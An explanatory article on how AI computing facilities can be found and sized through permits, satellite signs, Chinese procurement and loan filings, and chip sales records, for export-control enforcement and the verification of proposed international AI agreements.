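# How permits, sales records, human sources and whistleblowers can locate AI computing facilities

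## What is an AI compute facility, and why would anyone need to find one?

An AI compute facility is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses AI chips under a common owner or operator. AI chips are processors for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. The largest facilities use as much electricity as a city, and the smallest fit in a shipping container.

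People locate AI compute facilities in two broad ways. Physical detection relies on the shape of a site's buildings, its cooling equipment, its heat and its power use. Information gathering relies on people and on documents, including permits, company filings and sales records. The people may be sources whom an intelligence service interviews or recruits, or whistleblowers, who are insiders who report wrongdoing on their own initiative.

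### What a site contains

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks AI hardware. Its public database, *Data Centers*, counts buildings as one site if they share a hardware owner or an operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart, even if they don't share a computer network.

The chips sit in servers. One standard Nvidia server holds eight H100s along with ordinary processors, memory and network ports, and draws at most about 10.2 kW, according to Nvidia. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, and at a large modern site the cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes looking for this equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes an AI site from a warehouse or a factory.

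A site also needs staff, who leave traces too. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, researchers at Epoch AI saw fewer cars beside two finished buildings than beside the buildings next to them, and took this as a sign that those two were not yet fully running.

### Measuring size

A count of chips says little about capacity, because one model of chip can be several times faster than another. Researchers therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's formula is:

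H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a short format common in AI training. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Some authors define the unit by the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, which is half its speed on 8-bit numbers. Both methods give the same answer for a chip that, like the H100, is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. For a chip with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI's formula divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, so the chip counts for half as much as it would under the 16-bit definition. Estimates that include older or unusual chips can differ for this reason alone.

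Power is the other measure of size. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, according to NVIDIA, but its share of an eight-chip server's power is about 1.3 kW. Newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's figures work out to 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, and 1.27 kW for Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. One kilowatt per H100-equivalent is a fair working figure. This covers only IT power, the electricity drawn by the computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead add 20–50%.

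*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four sizes of facility to examine at what size a search for hidden ones would fail. The costs in the table below are based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI derived that figure for very large sites, so the costs for smaller ones are rough.

| H100-equivalents | IT power | Approximate cost | Everyday comparison |
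|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | $3.8 billion | Twice the electricity of a small city such as Albany, New York |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | $380 million | A fifth of Albany's electricity, in a building less than a third the size of a football pitch |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | $38 million | Cooling units like those on a hospital, a hotel or a supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kW | $3.8 million | One 12-metre container that uses as much electricity as a mid-size business |

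The biggest sites are far larger than any in this table. Colossus 2, for example, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Sites that large are easy to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites remain reliable down to about 10 MW. The smaller facilities in the lower rows are harder to find.

### Who looks for sites, and why

Export-control enforcers have the most immediate need to find these facilities. The United States restricts which AI chips Chinese buyers may obtain, and its officials have to watch for diversion, the movement of chips to a user or place other than the one named in the sale or export papers. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department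 tightened the restrictions with an interim rule that increases scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and limits remote access by Chinese companies, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Remote access makes enforcement harder because a restricted company can rent a chip's computing power from abroad while the chip stays where the export papers place it.

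Governments that want to check whether others are keeping an agreement on AI would be a second group of searchers, though this group is still hypothetical. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that rival states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can verify that the others are doing the same. They divide verification into two tasks: confirming that declared computing is what its owner claims, and establishing that nobody is running large amounts of undeclared computing. Without the second check, a state could open its known data centres to inspectors and break the rules in an undeclared facility, which is one that its owner was obliged to report but did not.

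The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they share a location, are joined by fast links or work together over a network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed this threshold. Each country would have 120 days to move its chips into declared sites and submit a register of their locations, types and quantities. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days.

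The draft sets the limit this low partly because private individuals rarely own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The other reason is how long so few chips would take to complete a banned training run. The draft bans any run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Sixteen H100s at their full rated 16-bit speed would need two years to reach that total. A hundred would need about four months, and a thousand less than twelve days. Real training runs are well below the rated speed, so they would take longer, perhaps twice as long. Even so, a site in the bottom row of the table could complete a banned run within a year.

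Other proposals set higher limits, though still low on the scale. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only four name a threshold. Of these, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence starting at 10¹⁷ operations per second, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require one starting at 10¹⁸. At the H100's 16-bit speed, those limits correspond to about 100 and 1,000 chips. Enforcing them would mean searching for sites small enough that satellites would probably miss them.

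No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for the one they propose does not yet exist. However, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its modest agenda covered shared testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Experts interviewed for the broadcaster VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to extend to comprehensive AI governance.

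Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included that understanding. Trump's own position is unclear. He has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", yet Mint also relays a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders want regulations. Neither an alert channel nor a promise about military decisions would require either country to declare any data centres.

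Domestic regulators have more ordinary reasons to know where sites are. Backup generators pollute the air, cooling can use a lot of water, and a new 100 MW customer affects the local grid. Officials have already searched for cryptocurrency mines, which also run large numbers of processors around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the US Energy Information Administration, which identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW.

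Researchers and journalists want to know how fast the industry is growing and who controls the capacity. Epoch AI built its database for the public, policymakers and investors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the first version, which covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026 the database held 96 sites, and Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The coverage figure is uncertain partly because the world total is itself an estimate.

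### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Answering one of these questions often leaves the other open. A sales record may show that a company bought 10,000 chips, but not which of its buildings they went to. A satellite image may clearly show an AI site without revealing who owns the chips inside.

A single site can involve several parties. At Abilene, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, and at any site, another company may own or operate the building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Rental agreements for particular sites are often secret. Epoch AI's data covers 96 sites, all of which researchers had already found. It includes a street address for 82, a chip owner for 86 and a user for only 71, and some of the owners and users are marked as likely or speculative.

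The most important information depends on who is looking for the facility. An inspector under the MIRI draft would need an address above all, because a team cannot visit a site it knows only from sales records. An export-control officer might start with the owner and work towards the address, and would now also need the user's name.

Searchers combine documents with physical signals. Epoch AI's researchers learned from the *New York Times* which Mississippi county had Amazon data centres. They scanned satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. With only the article or only the images, they would not have found the site, or at least not so quickly.

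Amazon was not hiding, and much of what outsiders know about large sites comes from owners who don't mind being found, or even enjoy it. The developer Crusoe published power and chip figures for Abilene in its 2024 impact report, and Elon Musk has posted on X about the Colossus sites. Other owners keep quiet for commercial reasons but still file their permits. A site is much harder to find when its owner is breaking a rule and actively concealing it, a case Koopmanschap and Barten assess separately. They expect searchers to find most unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They cannot rule out that concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 would go undetected, although they think those near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

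They also concede that the effects of concealment are under-investigated, and Epoch AI's record adds little evidence. The 54% of capacity missing from its database can't be read as the share that is hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States and mostly operational since 2024, and has not searched everywhere else with the same effort. Its success in locating the other 46% shows what a small team can do when owners leave the usual paper trail, but it is weak evidence about whether such a team could find a site whose owner takes care not to leave one.

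## What do permits and other public records reveal about a data centre?

A large data centre needs land, power, water and the consent of several public bodies. Securing each of these leaves a dated document, usually with an address. The order of the documents varies by place, but later ones generally contain more about power. Hardly any give the number of chips, so anyone who wants that number has to work it out from the power.

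### From the deed to the tax break

A deed shows the parcel, the buyer and the date of sale, but not what the buyer plans to build, and outsiders may not recognise the buyer's name. For example, Sidecat, LLC owns a 740-acre campus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio. An official announcement about a power plant on the same land, carried in Gas Processing News' *OPSB approves construction of Licking County (U.S.) natural gas-fired power plant* (2025), links Sidecat to Meta, the parent company of Facebook.

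If the land isn't already zoned for industry, the developer has to ask the local authority to rezone it. The application describes the intended use and often includes a site plan. The developer may not have a tenant yet, and the project can still shrink or fail. Formal records are limited at this stage, so the Pulitzer Center's *How To Investigate Data Centers' Impacts* (2026), a guide for reporters, suggests supplementing them with freedom-of-information requests, logs of officials' meetings with companies, and the financial filings of listed firms.

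Epoch AI's researchers find that building permit applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the facility's owner. A building permit won't normally show whether a hall will hold AI chips or ordinary ones, because the servers are not part of the building.

A grid connection request gives the power in megawatts, which is the figure searchers most want, along with a place and a planned start date. Utilities keep many of these requests confidential, and grid operators may publish only summaries. In 2024 MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new loads that included many large data centres. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* lists grid-operator data among the sources for its estimate of a Meta site in Louisiana.

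However, a request is only a claim about the future, and some requests are speculative. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Permit Hearing Broadens Ohio Data Center Debate* (2026) argues that speculative claims about future demand have now spread from utility cases into air permitting. Its example is a hearing on a draft air permit for a gas plant that would serve a large data centre project in north-west Ohio. Manufacturers share the grid with data centres and have their own reasons to doubt such projects, but the warning is fair because a permit can exist for a site that nobody builds.

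Air permits are probably the most useful of these records. Data centres normally need one because their backup diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit shows how many generators the owner plans and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site at peak load, and their total capacity is then a good estimate of the site's power. Some owners install much less, which Epoch AI finds increasingly common at the largest AI sites, and an estimate based on generators would then be too low.

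A site that burns gas for its main power supply also needs an air permit for its turbines and, in some states, approval from an energy regulator. The Ohio Administrative Code (2024) requires anyone who proposes a power plant to describe each generating unit and list every air-pollution permit the plant needs, so a searcher who finds the application knows which permits to look for. For example, Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2025) covers Socrates North, a 200 MW gas plant on 20 acres of the New Albany business park. It names the builder, Will-Power OH, and the customer, Sidecat, and gives the case number under which anyone can find the full decision and maps of the site.

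The applicant isn't always a developer. An electric utility is the applicant for a 72.9 MW fuel-cell plant in Hilliard, Ohio. The plant's link to Amazon has to be found in the project description in the Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB Report Certificate and Conditions* (2025), so a search of the state's files by company name alone could easily miss the plant.

Water permits can help estimate the size of a site that cools by evaporation. A permit document for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, gives the cooling towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons per minute. At the industry's standard conversion of 3 gallons per minute and 4,396 watts per ton of cooling, that is about 212 MW of heat. Epoch AI's researchers had estimated 210.5 MW from a satellite image of the seven towers. Many newer sites circulate the same water in a closed loop and use far less, so a small water permit doesn't prove that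 a site is small.

Local governments often grant tax breaks to attract data centres, and the contract usually names the company and the investment it promises. Epoch AI used one such agreement to study Goodnight, a site that the developer Crusoe is building. The promised investment can be used to roughly check a site's size. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $1 billion would pay for about 26 MW of IT power. But budgets can change a lot. The Pulitzer Center mentions a data centre in Michigan whose price rose from $7 billion to $16 billion, so a size estimate based on the first figure would have been more than half too low.

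All of these documents describe plans, and what a company builds can differ from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared official milestones with satellite images at one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis. It found enough inconsistencies to conclude that nobody should rely only on permits, official timelines or company publications.

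### How Epoch AI builds its database

Epoch AI's researchers find candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, social media, other organisations' databases and their own earlier list of AI computing clusters, but rarely through permits. Stargate Abilene was already on that list, for example, and the data company Aterio reported the Goodnight site. The researchers found other sites by accident. While looking for Meta's buildings in New Albany, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

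None of the discoveries that Epoch AI describes began with a permit. Some permits probably contribute indirectly, through outside databases that draw on them. The Federation of American Scientists names three such databases (Data Center Map, Baxtel and an atlas from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory) and warns that their accuracy and completeness vary. In principle, someone could search every local permit database for large orders of generators. Epoch AI's researchers already use AI tools to find and search such databases, but they describe doing this to learn more about data centres they have already heard of.

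Permits become much more useful once researchers have a candidate site. A news story may give only a county, and if researchers can't find the site in satellite images, a permit often supplies the address. Even before anyone has cleared the land, a permit can show how many buildings to expect. It can also show who owns the facility. Researchers can then use satellite images to track how much of the plan has been built by checking when roofs and cooling equipment appear.

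The next task is to estimate power. The researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and infer how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. In theory, the cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, because the same unit can run at different settings. In practice, the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of other estimates where Epoch AI had them. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had tuned it on the same reference data. They estimate an 80% chance that any given estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

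Misidentifying the equipment causes much bigger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, because their cooling equipment is hard to analyse from above.

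A second formula converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and network parts inside each server. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. The formula also depends on the type of chip, which the researchers usually have to infer from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

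They compare several estimates where they can. For Abilene they had six, ranging from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and settled on 147 MW. Others can make similar checks from public material. Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* counted ten gas turbines in an image of Abilene and multiplied by the manufacturer's figure of 36.8 MW each. The result, 368 MW, agreed with public reports about the on-site plant.

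Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* database began with 13 sites. It covered 75 on 4 August 2026 and 96 four months later, by which time its estimated share of the world's AI computing capacity had roughly tripled. Epoch AI puts the combined IT power of the 96 sites at 15.1 GW, an average of about 157 MW per site. Most leads come from news and announcements, so the method works best on sites that someone has already discussed publicly.

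### From a permit to a number of chips

The public records for Prometheus, Meta's site in New Albany, are unusually good. The site consists of conventional data centres, leased buildings and rows of weatherproof tents. Ohio has approved three gas plants to power the tents, and the first, Socrates South, stands next to a group of six tents. The calculation below uses that plant's permit to estimate the number of chips in those six tents.

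| Step | Result | How far off it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the generating equipment | 258 MW | Another list of the same equipment comes to at least 284 MW |
| Subtract redundancy | 200 MW | Up to 258 MW if the owner ran every unit at once |
| Divide by an overhead of 1.3 | 154 MW of IT power | 143 MW at an overhead of 1.4; 167 MW at 1.2 |
| Divide by 0.88 kW per H100-equivalent | 175,000 H100-equivalents | About 106,000 if the chips were H100s |

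The first figure comes from Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*, which used the siting board's permit documents. The plant has 15 gas turbines and 15 smaller gas engines, which together can produce up to 258 MW under design conditions. The Reporting Project's *Williams energy company offers details of power plant*, a local news report, gives the same list of units, which came from the builder. The unit capacities in Global Energy Monitor's *Socrates South Power Generation Project* add up to more, so even this first step has an error of about 10%. A turbine's output varies with temperature and altitude, and sources don't always quote it for the same conditions.

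The plant's official rating is only 200 MW. The most likely reason for the gap is redundancy. The plant has no grid connection to fall back on, and 58 MW of spare capacity would cover the loss of any two turbines. If the searcher had only the equipment list and didn't allow for spare capacity, the final answer would be 29% too high.

The third step removes the electricity that goes to cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI gives 1.3 as the typical ratio of total power to IT power. Its default is 1.2 for Google, Amazon and similar companies, and 1.4 for others. Tents with improvised cooling could fall anywhere in that range, so this step adds an error of about 8% in either direction.

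The type of chip affects the estimate most. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that the site uses Nvidia's B300, and its figures work out to 0.88 kW per H100-equivalent. An actual H100 needs about 1.45 kW, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. If Meta had filled the tents with H100s, the same electricity would support about 40% less computing. Nothing in the permit identifies the chip. The estimate ranges from about 98,000 H100-equivalents with every assumption at its lowest to about 244,000 with every assumption at its highest.

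Epoch AI's timeline also works out to about 175,000 for these tents, but the agreement proves little because the table uses Epoch AI's figures for overhead and power per chip. A better test came on 31 August 2026, when the company RAAD filmed the site with an infrared drone. The roof vents of four of the six tents were hot, and the turbines in operation had a combined capacity of 138.8 MW. So 67% of the tents were running on 69% of the plant's rated power. This is good evidence that the plant powers the tents and that 200 MW is the right figure to start from, but it doesn't test the assumption about chips.

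The permit also provided early notice of the project, since Ohio's board approved Socrates South on 9 June 2025, almost 15 months before the drone flight. According to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO Chair French Senate Energy Presentation*, the board's reviews take between 45 and 150 days depending on the type of project, so the public file opens only a few months before construction can start.

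The same calculation works less well for the third plant, Socrates the Younger. Knox Pages' *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2026) reports that the board approved it at 250 MW, which would imply about 219,000 H100-equivalents. That is 25% more than the 175,000 Epoch AI expects from the buildings, based on six more tents with the same power as the earlier ones. Either the new tents will be denser or the plant will have more spare capacity.

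A more serious limitation is that the gas plants power only part of the site. Cleanview notes that other buildings on the campus draw from the grid. On 31 August, the tents accounted for 103 MW of the estimated 471 MW of IT power at Prometheus. Someone relying only on Ohio's power-plant files would have missed more than three-quarters of the capacity then in operation.

Epoch AI has revised its figures for Prometheus. In November 2025 it expected the site to pass 1 GW of total power in May 2026. By the end of August the site had reached only about 610 MW, assuming an overhead of 1.3, and Epoch AI now expects it to pass 1 GW in about April 2027. The revision came partly from an industry expert who knew the project and told the researchers that five of the buildings were ordinary data centres and that the first tent was not for AI. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that this information cut the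 estimate of the site's final capacity from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1.0 million. The researchers had not found the mistake from their permits and satellite images of New Albany.

### Gaps in the records

Meta files its Ohio applications through Sidecat, and the power company Williams files through Will-Power OH. Affiliates like these are legal and common. They make a first search harder, but once a document connects Sidecat to Meta, a searcher can link every other Sidecat filing to Meta. The state of Ohio made that connection in a press release. Where no official names the parent company, a searcher has to look for a shared address, director or lawyer in the company register, and may find nothing.

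Project names can be just as uninformative. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's list of new gas and fuel-cell plants, which total about 4,700 MW, includes two called PCX1 and PCX2. But the list also gives their capacities and case numbers, so a reader can look up the files. Information is harder to get earlier in a project, because developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements during negotiations. Residents may not learn which company is coming until the developer files a formal application, or later.

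Public access to records depends heavily on where the site is. Local governments differ in which permits they put online, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out that state and local laws keep some construction information private. A site's records can also be split between two states. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but its owner put gas turbines across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Anyone who checked only Tennessee's air permits would have missed much of the data centre's power supply.

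Some equipment has no permit. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Building Massive Gigawatt Data Centers* relays a report that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought 35 portable gas turbines to Memphis without air permits. The turbines could power 50,000 homes and drew wide attention. At a smaller site, or one with fewer neighbours, the lack of permits might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Public records reveal the least about tenants. The landowner, the builder and the power company each need approval from a public body, but a company that rents computing power inside a finished building usually doesn't. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre can fail to show who uses it and how much of it they use. Permits are therefore much better evidence of where a site is than of who trains models there.

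### Planned data centres in western China

Public records in China can be more specific about chips than any American permit. They include some of the documents produced when local governments approve investment projects and when public bodies and companies invite bids for equipment. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to show that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in the country's western deserts.

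The documents covered 39 projects that local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved in the last quarter of 2024, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). The chips were H100s and H200s, which Chinese companies could not legally buy without an American licence, and the US government had granted none. At about 1.45 kW each, 115,000 of these chips would need about 167 MW of IT power, slightly more than the six tents beside Socrates South.

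About 70% of that capacity was to go into one compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* puts the compound's share at around 80,500 chips. Some filings described individual projects in detail. The Decoder's *Bloomberg: China's AI expansion in Xinjiang relies on Nvidia chips* recounts that the energy company Nyocor planned a first phase of 250 H100 servers, or about 2,000 chips, which it intended to lease to a firm called Infinigence AI. Here the documents named the tenant, which American permits seldom do.

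The journalists confirmed that construction in Yiwu was under way and that by June 2025 at least seven of the 39 projects had broken ground or won contracts to supply AI computing. They could not confirm that the chips existed. The documents contained no explanation of how the companies would obtain them, and Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so. It also found no evidence that the smaller number already in the country had gone to central sites. Eight operators in Yiwu ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then cancelled. The regional government and the responsible ministry didn't reply.

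American officials thought only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, less than a quarter of what the plans called for. People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg they knew of no smuggling network that could deliver more than 100,000 chips to one place. Nvidia argued that smuggled chips, which it doesn't repair or support, are a poor basis for a data centre, though the company had an obvious interest in playing down smuggling. The plans may also have been inflated. Local authorities were offering free electricity quotas and operating subsidies, which would give an operator a reason to promise more chips than it could get.

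Even so, the documents led the journalists to a building programme in Xinjiang that none of the people familiar with the US investigations had known about. Those people were following chip exports, and other parts of the US government may well have seen the construction in overhead imagery. But the journalists found dozens of planned sites in the Chinese filings. They also learned which chips the operators wanted, information that no satellite image could have shown.

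Later tenders were just as open. A news story on LexisNexis describes one in which a company owned by a county government in Jiangsu sought 48 servers containing 384 H200s, and a much larger one from Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, used Xinjiang procurement records from 2024 and 2025 to identify processors that local institutions wanted to buy. Many of the processors named in these records were too weak for export controls to cover.

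It is unclear whether the Xinjiang projects ever received their chips. In November 2025, Al Bayan's *China bans the use of foreign chips in government data centres*, an Arabic-language article relaying a Reuters report, said that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. Sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. According to one source, a project in a north-western province that had planned to use Nvidia chips was suspended before construction began. The article doesn't identify the project, so we can't tell whether it was one of the 39.

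A year later, Bloomberg's journalists found stronger evidence about another site in loan documents, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan against computing hardware at a Shanghai data centre. The lender's filing to Chinese regulators included a serial number, which the journalists looked up in a public warranty database. It belonged to a GB300 NVL72 made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company. This rack holds 72 advanced Nvidia chips and cannot legally be shipped to China without an American licence.

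Such a filing is better evidence of real chips than an investment plan, because a lender wants its collateral to exist, but it covers far less. Another company at the site disclosed a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers, but gave no serial numbers for the H200 servers, which makes them harder to trace. A third, Shanghai Longjie, borrowed 200 million yuan against servers with chips of the same generation as the H100 and H200, but the report doesn't give their number. The journalists call the hardware in the filings a fraction of what the data centre would need, since local media say it is designed for up to 800,000 servers. The filings would not include hardware that nobody had pledged for a loan.

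The serial number also couldn't show how the rack had reached Shanghai. The journalists asked Gigabyte who had bought the rack and when, but the company declined to answer, citing company policy.

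## How far can sales records trace chips to their owners?

Gigabyte presumably knows who bought the rack in Shanghai, because server makers record what they sell and to whom. Nearly every other company that handles an AI chip on its way to a data centre keeps such records too. Anyone who could combine them could follow most chips from one owner to the next, but the records are private and the companies operate in several countries, so outsiders have to work from published totals.

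### From the factory to the data centre

Most companies that design AI chips have no chip factory of their own, so they pay a foundry to make the chips on silicon wafers. A packaging company then joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that AI chips need. Server makers build the finished chips into servers, which they sell to the final buyer directly or through a distributor.

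| Step | Typical record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafer orders, with the name of the chip's designer | The foundry, usually TSMC |
| Packaging | Number of finished chips that passed testing | TSMC or a specialist packaging company |
| First sale | Invoice with the chip model, quantity and price | The designer, such as Nvidia |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers and the customer's order | A server maker, such as Foxconn, Dell or Supermicro |
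| Export and import | Declaration of the goods, their value and the recipient | The shipper and the customs authorities |
| Final purchase | Invoice, delivery address and warranty registration | The distributor and the buyer |
| Installation and rental | Equipment inventory, leases and customer accounts | The data centre's operator and the cloud company |

Counting is feasible near the top of the table because few companies do the work. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Every AI chip needs both a processor and memory, so an inspector with access to these four companies' records could count most new chips by either component. Anyone who wanted to make chips secretly would have to falsify both sets of records. The main exception is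 China's own production. Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates and news reports for Huawei's AI chips.

American export rules also require companies that make or package advanced chips to know something about their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, added due-diligence procedures for these companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

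Records become harder to link after the first sale. Nvidia sells much of its hardware to server makers and distributors, who sell it on. In the year to January 2026, about 20% of its revenue came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, but Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data centre revenue from these customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. It has to estimate its figures for indirect customers from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

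Resale adds more steps between the original sale and the current owner. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, had 17,000 mostly older chips at the end of 2022, and Epoch AI assumes it retired about half of them the following year. A retired chip may still work, and a second-hand buyer wouldn't appear in Nvidia's accounts.

Cloud companies also rent chips from one another. Microsoft, for example, rents computing power from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers, so only the cloud companies' customer accounts would identify the user. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company. It also simplifies joint ownership, counting all of Colossus 2 under xAI even though outside investors own part of it.

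### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

Epoch AI's ownership data starts from the total number of chips sold. For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses comments from earnings calls to divide the company's reported revenue among chip models, then uses average prices to convert the revenue into numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates the Nvidia totals as the most reliable and those for Amazon's Trainium chips as the least, because analysts have published little about Trainium.

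The researchers then divide Nvidia's chips among the buyers. Nvidia doesn't publish a list of customers, but it has said that four or five large ones bring in about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI takes these to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and, in some quarters, Meta. These five companies are known as hyperscalers. Financial analysts have estimated how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from most of them. They estimate that Microsoft accounts for 19% of total revenue, or about 21% of data centre revenue.

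A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because the biggest buyers pay less. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price would suggest, by a factor of:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If buyers who get a 5–10% discount make up half the market, their share of chips is 1.03 to 1.06 times their share of revenue. Microsoft's 21% of revenue therefore corresponds to about 22% of the chips Nvidia sells outside China.

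Meta's purchasing plans provide a rough check on the analysts' estimates. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 chips of the H100's generation that year, which would have been about 12.5% of Nvidia's sales of them. This is close to the roughly 11% that the analysts' estimates implied, though Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan. For 2025 the researchers raised Meta's share to about 13%, because a constant 11% would have meant that Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending fell in a year when Meta was building AI sites as fast as it could.

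Smaller owners can be easier to measure. Before CoreWeave listed its shares in 2025, it disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch AI calculated from the growth in both figures since the previous year that each added chip needed about 1,472 watts, within 2% of its own engineering estimate. CoreWeave later published only its power capacity, so Epoch AI used this wattage per chip, and similar figures for newer chips, to estimate how many chips CoreWeave had added. It estimated that CoreWeave held 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 811,000 to 866,000. Epoch AI estimated xAI's holdings from the capacity of its Memphis sites, so that estimate would miss chips still in storage.

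Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, and Epoch AI assigns all of these chips to the company that designed them. That assumption is becoming less reliable for Google's TPUs. Broadcom, which helps design and supply them, says the AI developer Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to end up with 10–20% of the TPUs made in 2026.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or about 78%, to a company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

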